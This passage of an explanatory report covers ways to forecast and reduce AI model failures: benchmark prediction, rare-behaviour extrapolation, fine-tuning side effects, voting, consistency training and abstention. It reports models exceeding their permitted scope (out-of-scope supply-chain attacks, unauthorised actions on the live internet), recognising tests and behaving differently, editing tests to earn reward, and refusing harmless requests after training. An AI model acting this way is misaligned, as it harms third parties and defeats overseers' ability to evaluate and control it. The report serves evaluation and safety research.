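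A mistake in the network's router gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended, so the test was not quite the one the forecast was about. One failed forecast is also too little evidence to judge anyone's calibration. The definite forecast was still useful, because without it nobody could have said afterwards how surprising the result was.

### From one task to another

A benchmark score is a poor predictor of how a model will perform on a new task. If a model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, the score doesn't indicate which problems it will solve, let alone how well it will handle a set of contracts. The natural baseline for predicting success on each question is the model's average accuracy. Because this forecast is the same for every question, its AUROC is 0.5.

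Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. They then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks against these rubrics, on scales from 0 to 5 or above. Its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. They also measured how easily someone could guess each answer.

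The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, one 14-billion-weight reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, have demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of them right. The harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3% on it.

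For each model, the researchers trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer that question correctly. They compared these programs with a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words.

| Forecast based on | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
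|---|---|---|---|
| demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| average accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The demand ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. They were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the average gap between the forecast and the actual success rate was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

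Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 means the program ranks a success above a failure 88% of the time, which is different from getting 88% of its forecasts right.

The forecasts became much worse for reasoning models on new benchmarks. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, the AUROC for o1, an early reasoning model, fell from 0.81 on new tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong, which makes it difficult to learn when they fail. If so, the problem will be worse for current models, which are much stronger than o1. The ratings also can't account for the prompt sensitivity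 described earlier, since two wordings of one question will usually get the same ratings and therefore the same forecast.

### From a few trials to many

Suppose that a tester runs a model $n$ times on independent inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

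After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. This doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 500 (0.2%), because a model that fails that often still has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 clean runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the inputs that matter. A thousand greedy runs of one prompt on a repeatable server count as a single trial, because they all produce the same output. A hundred samples from each of ten prompts provide a good deal of evidence about those prompts but little about any others.

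A report of zero failures should therefore include the number of runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), UK AISI found in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it had a smaller set of tests. With 46 runs or fewer, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate as high as Sol's 6.3%.

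Some runs give a model no real opportunity to fail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models often refused to engage with some of the work. A model can hardly sabotage a task it refuses to do, so a tester should leave such runs out of $n$.

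Counting failures also misses differences in risk between queries. A model may have a 10% chance of giving dangerous instructions in reply to one query and a 0.01% chance in reply to another, but a single run of each will probably show no failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every test query. The estimate comes either from the model's token probabilities or from sampling many answers to the same query.

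They then take the ten highest values and use them to forecast how high the probability will go in a much larger set. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fit to those ten values. In an example with invented numbers, one query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in $n$. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$. A tester who saw nothing worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance would then forecast that a large release will include a query that works a tenth of the time.

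Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the queries after a transformation. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the method's average error was less than two percentage points. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and a low forecast gives a developer false confidence.

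The forecast's advantage over the baseline was smaller on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions that set up the assistant. In cases where no instructions in the small test made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast missed the highest probability by 14 percentage points on average, and the baseline missed it by 18.

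Small risks can add up even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 99.3%.

Unlike the $3/n$ bound, these forecasts depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If one unusual phrase makes a model misbehave and nothing similar appears in the test, the ten highest values will not reflect it. The experiments also extrapolated only to sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test, always with the same kind of query. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal would not keep to the same kind of query.

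### From training data to behaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that the training data don't suggest. In one case, training on insecure code led to malicious answers on other subjects. A developer would like to know about such effects before paying for the training, and the simplest way to look for them is to have someone read the data.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well researchers and language models could predict the effects of training data, using 64 sets whose effects were known. Machine learning researchers predicted an effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86% on the same sets, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

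The model's result is encouraging, but a developer has a harder task, because they usually don't know whether a data set has any side effect. All 64 sets changed the model's behaviour in some known way. Suppose 1% of data sets have a harmful side effect, and a screening model correctly classifies 86% of harmful sets and 86% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 sets, it would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 139 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 6% of the flagged sets would be harmful.

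*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from a model's internal activity. The researchers studied training data that gives a model a preference without openly mentioning it. They had the original model read examples from this data and averaged its internal activity at the last token of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Without changing the weights, they used the altered answers as a forecast of what fine-tuning would do.

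| Preference, Qwen3-14B | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed nearly all of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on neutral data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference did not cause most of that fall.

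Wang, Xu and colleagues compared their method with keyword searches, a language model that read the data, and random changes to the model's activity, all of which did badly. They did not compare it with a forecast of no change. Over these four preferences, that forecast is wrong by 46 points on average and their method by 40.5. Over their four tests of unsafe answers, the average errors are almost equal, at 4.2 points for the no-change forecast and 4.0 for their method. The comparison is also biased towards the method, because the researchers chose the multiple that gave the best result instead of fixing it beforehand. A fair test would choose the multiple on some data sets and make forecasts for others.

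The method used about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on the panda data took only 42 minutes on one processor, so a developer with a model of this size could fine-tune it and observe the result. The saving would matter more for a much larger model or for hundreds of candidate data sets.

A developer can also do a short trial run after reading the data and before training in full. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines such runs with statistics about the data to predict how well a fine-tuned model will perform. It does not assess safety, so a prediction of good performance is not evidence that the data are harmless.

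### When the test differs from use

All these forecasts assume that the test resembles later use. More runs make a test's result more precise, but they can't correct a difference between the test and real use. A developer can reduce this difference by taking test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. However, users may ask a new model to do things they never asked of the old one.

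A model that recognises a test creates a more serious problem, because it may behave differently for that reason alone. If a model recognises a share $r$ of the test runs, misbehaves at rate $a$ in those and at rate $b$ in the others, the tester measures

$$m = ra + (1-r)b.$$

If the model recognises 60% of the runs as tests and never misbehaves in them, a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% means that it misbehaves in 5% of the other runs. If it recognises every run, the test gives no information about how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, however many runs there are. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

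Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI named such recognition as the main limitation of its results on GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye, Astra sometimes identified an action as out of scope but took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless. A model may be more likely to reason this way when it treats its environment as a simulation than when it is working on a real company's network.

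Different tests can rank two models in opposite orders. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares UK AISI's results with OpenAI's. In one OpenAI honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, the misbehaviour rate was 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra. In more realistic work settings, the rates differed only two- or threefold. The post concludes that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause, and claims that other explanations are hard to find.

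UK AISI's figure for Astra may also be higher because the model is more capable. The figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. This is compatible with the post's explanation, which may still be right. OpenAI's own claims on this point are fairly cautious. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that this absence should be considered alongside the findings on whether the model recognises tests.

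Some evidence comes from unplanned incidents outside simulations. In a routine test, UK AISI gave several models the same cyber security challenge, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can turn such incidents into new tests, which UK AISI considers valuable for judging later models. But it says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

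## Reducing the unpredictability that comes from the model

The right way to make a model fail less often depends on whether its failures vary between attempts, build up over many steps, change with the prompt's wording, or happen every time. A remedy for one pattern can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Voting on repeated attempts

If a model's answers to a question vary, an operator can ask several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. A vote among five attempts is then right when at least three of them are:

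$$P_5(p) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

If single attempts are right 70% of the time, the vote is right 84% of the time. If they are right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 32% of the time, because voting favours whatever answer the model gives most often. (If the wrong answers are scattered over many options, a right answer with 40% of the votes may still win.)

The effect of a five-way majority vote on a benchmark score depends on how the failures are distributed across questions. A model that passes every question 70% of the time improves to 84%. A model that always passes half the questions and passes each of the others 40% of the time also averages 70%, but the vote lowers its score to 66%.

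Hägele and colleagues tested averaging instead of voting. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each with a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten separate groups of the same size. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias did not change, so error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, fell as groups grew. Any average of independent samples behaves this way, so the experiment mainly confirms that the theory applies to real model answers.

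Averaging and voting have different effects on a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. In the middle row below, the score is the share of correct attempts.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| one attempt | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| average of five | 0.360 | 0.048 | 0.408 |
| vote among five | 0.466 | 0.217 | 0.683 |

Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the model's confidence, but the option with the highest average is still likely to be wrong. Voting makes the answer steadier but, on this question, increases the bias.

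Five attempts cost about five times as much as one. It is a warning sign when agreement rises with more votes but accuracy on questions with known answers does not. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which had models check altered mathematical solutions, reports an extreme case. On one measure, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with majority voting. Voting lowers accuracy only on questions with a pass rate below 50%, so if both figures are accuracies on the same questions, voting alone could not have pushed the score below about 53%, and some other setting probably changed too.

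Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the majority vote's low score to these shared errors, though counting weaker models' votes equally would also have lowered it.

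*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between voters, $n$ votes are only as concentrated as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Correlation does not always prevent a large vote from reaching the right answer, however. According to the same paper, the error that remains after unlimited votes is the probability that the voters' shared circumstances leave each of them less than 50% likely to be right.

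### Actions that cannot be undone

Comparing complete attempts requires each one to start from the same situation. An agent can draft a payment five times and vote on the drafts, but it can't make the payment five times and keep the best result. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world because an operator usually can't restore the starting state.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made outside it. Some of those changes have an acceptable remedy, such as a refund, and others have none. In a closed test environment, software can roll back both the context and the outside changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that does this and keeps a record of failed attempts for use in the next attempt.

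Restoring only the agent can make matters worse. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that makes a bank transfer and then returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. On the retry, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transaction and pays again. Ordinary software that generates the number and reuses it on retries would prevent this mistake. Most other outside effects have no such protection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that very few agent systems can undo a payment or a deletion.

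### A million small steps

For long tasks, an operator can take a vote on each step instead of on the final result, which stops an error before later steps depend on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

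Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for every move. It repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With an error rate of 0.2% per call, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 1.5% chance of finishing this puzzle correctly, and requiring a lead of three gives 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

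Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and the system made every move correctly. They also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding suspect replies also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to fail. One of these steps needed 18 rounds of voting.

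The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt included a strategy that works for any even number of discs, so the model never had to plan. Each call needed only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The steps were about equally easy, software could compare answers by exact match, and the researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but wanted to test whether language models could carry out a known plan. They leave open how many important tasks can be divided this way. The method also required a large number of calls, more than three million.

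*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested o4-mini on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places along a row in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. With one move per call, the model failed beyond $n=11$, or 143 moves. It almost always got most moves right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on such moves, for example from 40% to 23% when the winning answer must lead by three votes.

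Their remedy is to look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The model plans eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on the move that these plans contain. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle up to $n=13$. However, the system accepts unanimous first votes without looking ahead, so it misses errors that every vote shares. Different moves were hard for different models, which suggests that mixing models would help with these errors.

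A check on each step can catch shared errors if it relies on something other than the model's own judgement, such as a puzzle's rules or a program's tests. A second language model is a weaker check. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models that reviewed agents' work missed small factual errors in long texts and subtle misuse of tools, and had trouble telling useful exploration from wasted effort. Before relying on a checker, an operator can plant known errors at various steps and count how many the checker finds.

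### Training on more varied prompts

When a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, a developer can train it on many wordings of the same task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 48 data sets, then tested them on 11 data sets from other kinds of task. They scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer, with a maximum score of 1. Llama3.2-1B scored 0.363 on the worst prompt template after training on many templates, compared with 0.210 after training on one template per data set.

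The improvement left most of the problem in place. With every method tested, the difference between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, several of the methods significantly lowered the worst template's score. Putting all the templates for an example into one training batch narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the best score, so a developer who tracks only the gap would mistake this for progress.

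Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a penalty for giving different answers to different templates. On held-out data from the training tasks, it gave both Llama models the closest agreement between templates. On new tasks, however, simply varying the templates usually worked as well or better.

Adversarial training includes inputs altered to make the model fail. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on two kinds of altered message and tested it on seven others. Against new changes of a similar type, such as deleted or swapped characters, the filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on all of them. Against homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, it was 19.8 points behind.

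Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. One explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, is that some features predict the right answer well but become unreliable when the input changes slightly, so a model that stops using them loses useful information. Generating new attacks at every training step also multiplies the computation required, and a defence against one class of attack can weaken the model against another, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). Even a perfect result on known attacks does not guarantee stability on new inputs, as the theorems on verifying stability showed.

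### Teaching a model to ignore a misleading addition

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore misleading additions to a prompt and respond as it would without them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a clean prompt. The developer then adds a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt and trains the model to give the same answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the clean one, over the final stretch of text that both prompts share.

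BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Across two sets of such requests, the model answered an average of 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. But ACT protected much less against jailbreaks, which succeeded 38.1% of the time over two tests, compared with 5.7% after BCT. The tests mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones, so these figures probably overstate the protection against new ones.

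BCT trains the model to repeat its own answer to the clean prompt, so it can also make a bad answer consistent. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on harmful requests that the model already refused in their clean form.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested inputs that differed more from the training data. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training, using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. Correct hints lost about as much influence, so the models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

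The position of the hint also affected how well some methods worked. All the training hints came before the question. When the test hints did too, every method removed at least 80% of the harm from wrong hints. When the test hints came after the answer options, ACT and a similar method based on attention removed only 14% to 28%. The original BCT recipe varies the position of the hints, so a developer who follows it may see less of this problem. One trained model also answered D to 54% of questions without a hint, which made it look resistant to hints for other letters.

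*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found better transfer in models fine-tuned on bad advice. The fine-tuning prompt openly asked for the bad behaviour, to discourage the model from showing it elsewhere. After the models were also trained with BCT, rewordings of that request and indirect prompts led to misaligned answers at most 4% of the time, but the strongest instruction to be malicious still had a noticeable effect. The test used only 17 prompts, but together with the results on hints it suggests consistency training can work better on rewordings of a familiar cue than on new kinds of cues.

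### Errors on every attempt

If a model gets a question wrong every time, taking a majority vote over its attempts won't correct the answer. Repeatable serving only ensures that the lawyer sees the same invented case each time, and fine-tuning that widens the gap between nearly tied outputs can strengthen the model's preference for that case. The correction has to come from outside the model's own answers.

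A developer who knows the cause can correct the training data. In the earlier example, a short period of training on secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But the model may not learn the intended lesson from corrected data. Gupta and colleagues changed the BCT targets to reflect whether each hint was right, hoping that the model would learn to resist only the wrong hints. Mostly, this only weakened its resistance to wrong hints. The developer needs to test a correction on new examples of the same error, because a model can memorise the corrected ones.

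If the training objective is at fault, the developer has to change what earns the reward, because more training towards the same objective won't help. An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests, and further training will make it do so more reliably.

Checking answers against an outside source catches errors without retraining the model. A clerk can look up the lawyer's case in a court database, and a program can be run against tests that the agent can't edit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. It accepts 875 answers, of which 20 (2.3%) are wrong, and leaves 125 for a person to review. If the checker is another model that tends to miss the same kinds of errors, and it catches only 20% of the wrong answers while still rejecting 5% of the right ones, 8.6% of the accepted answers are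 wrong.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case. If a wrong answer costs $c_w$, an abstention costs $c_a$ and a right answer costs nothing, the system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds

$$1-\frac{c_a}{c_w}.$$

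If a mistake is ten times as bad as an abstention, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. A model whose instructions don't include a threshold may apply a very different one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B used a threshold of about 39%, which would be right only if a mistake were about 1.6 times as bad as an abstention.

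A system that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers, even if it picks which answers to withhold at random. If it gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and withholds a random fifth of its answers, about 160 wrong answers remain, but they are still about 20% of the answers it gives. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

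*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with probability scores for choosing which 80% of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's answers to give. On a science benchmark, the error rate was 27.1% when the model checked its own answers and 36.9% when the choice was based on average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking had a smaller advantage, at 39.5% compared with 44.4%, and a simpler probability score did better than both, at 37.5%. The main limit of abstention for consistent errors is that a model can be confident about a misconception. Models may also decline questions they could have answered. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), two older GPT models instructed to abstain without enough evidence declined 10% of answerable questions.

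### Narrowing what the system may do

An operator can also avoid giving a system the tasks it fails. This works best when the failures are consistent, because repeated trials then show which tasks to exclude. But twenty successes in a row don't prove that a task is safe, because the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Operators can limit an agent's actions as well as its tasks. An operator might let an agent read files freely, require a way to reverse any change it makes, and have a person approve every deletion or payment. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into small steps makes such limits easier to enforce, because each call needs little information and can affect little. The limits also rule out some useful work and take up the time of the people who give approval. If users keep asking for exceptions, or staff approve requests without reading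 them, the limits are no longer working.

The table below matches each measured symptom to a method.

| Measured symptom | Method | Remaining risk | Test that shows improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary, but the right one is the most common | vote on or average several attempts | questions on which a wrong answer is the most common | accuracy on new questions, grouped by single-attempt pass rate |
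| Success falls as tasks get longer | small steps, each with a vote or an outside check | a bad plan, or one step that is usually wrong | success on full-length tasks, and the pass rate of the hardest step |
| Answers change with the wording | training on varied prompts | unfamiliar wordings and tasks | a higher worst-wording score on new tasks, with no fall in the best |
| Jailbreaks or misleading hints change the answer | adversarial or consistency training | new kinds of attack, lost accuracy, ignored good hints | unseen attacks, hints in new places, correct hints and harmless requests |
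| The same error every time, with a known cause | corrected data or objective | the model learns only the corrected examples | fresh examples of the error, plus tests of other behaviour |
| The same error every time, with an unknown cause | outside verification | errors that the check also misses | the share of planted errors caught, and of right answers rejected |
| Most wrong answers have low confidence | abstention | confident errors, and unanswered easy questions | a lower error rate at the same coverage |
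| Failures cluster in certain tasks, or nobody can undo them | narrower permitted use | rare failures within the limits | the failure rate on permitted tasks, and the number of blocked actions |
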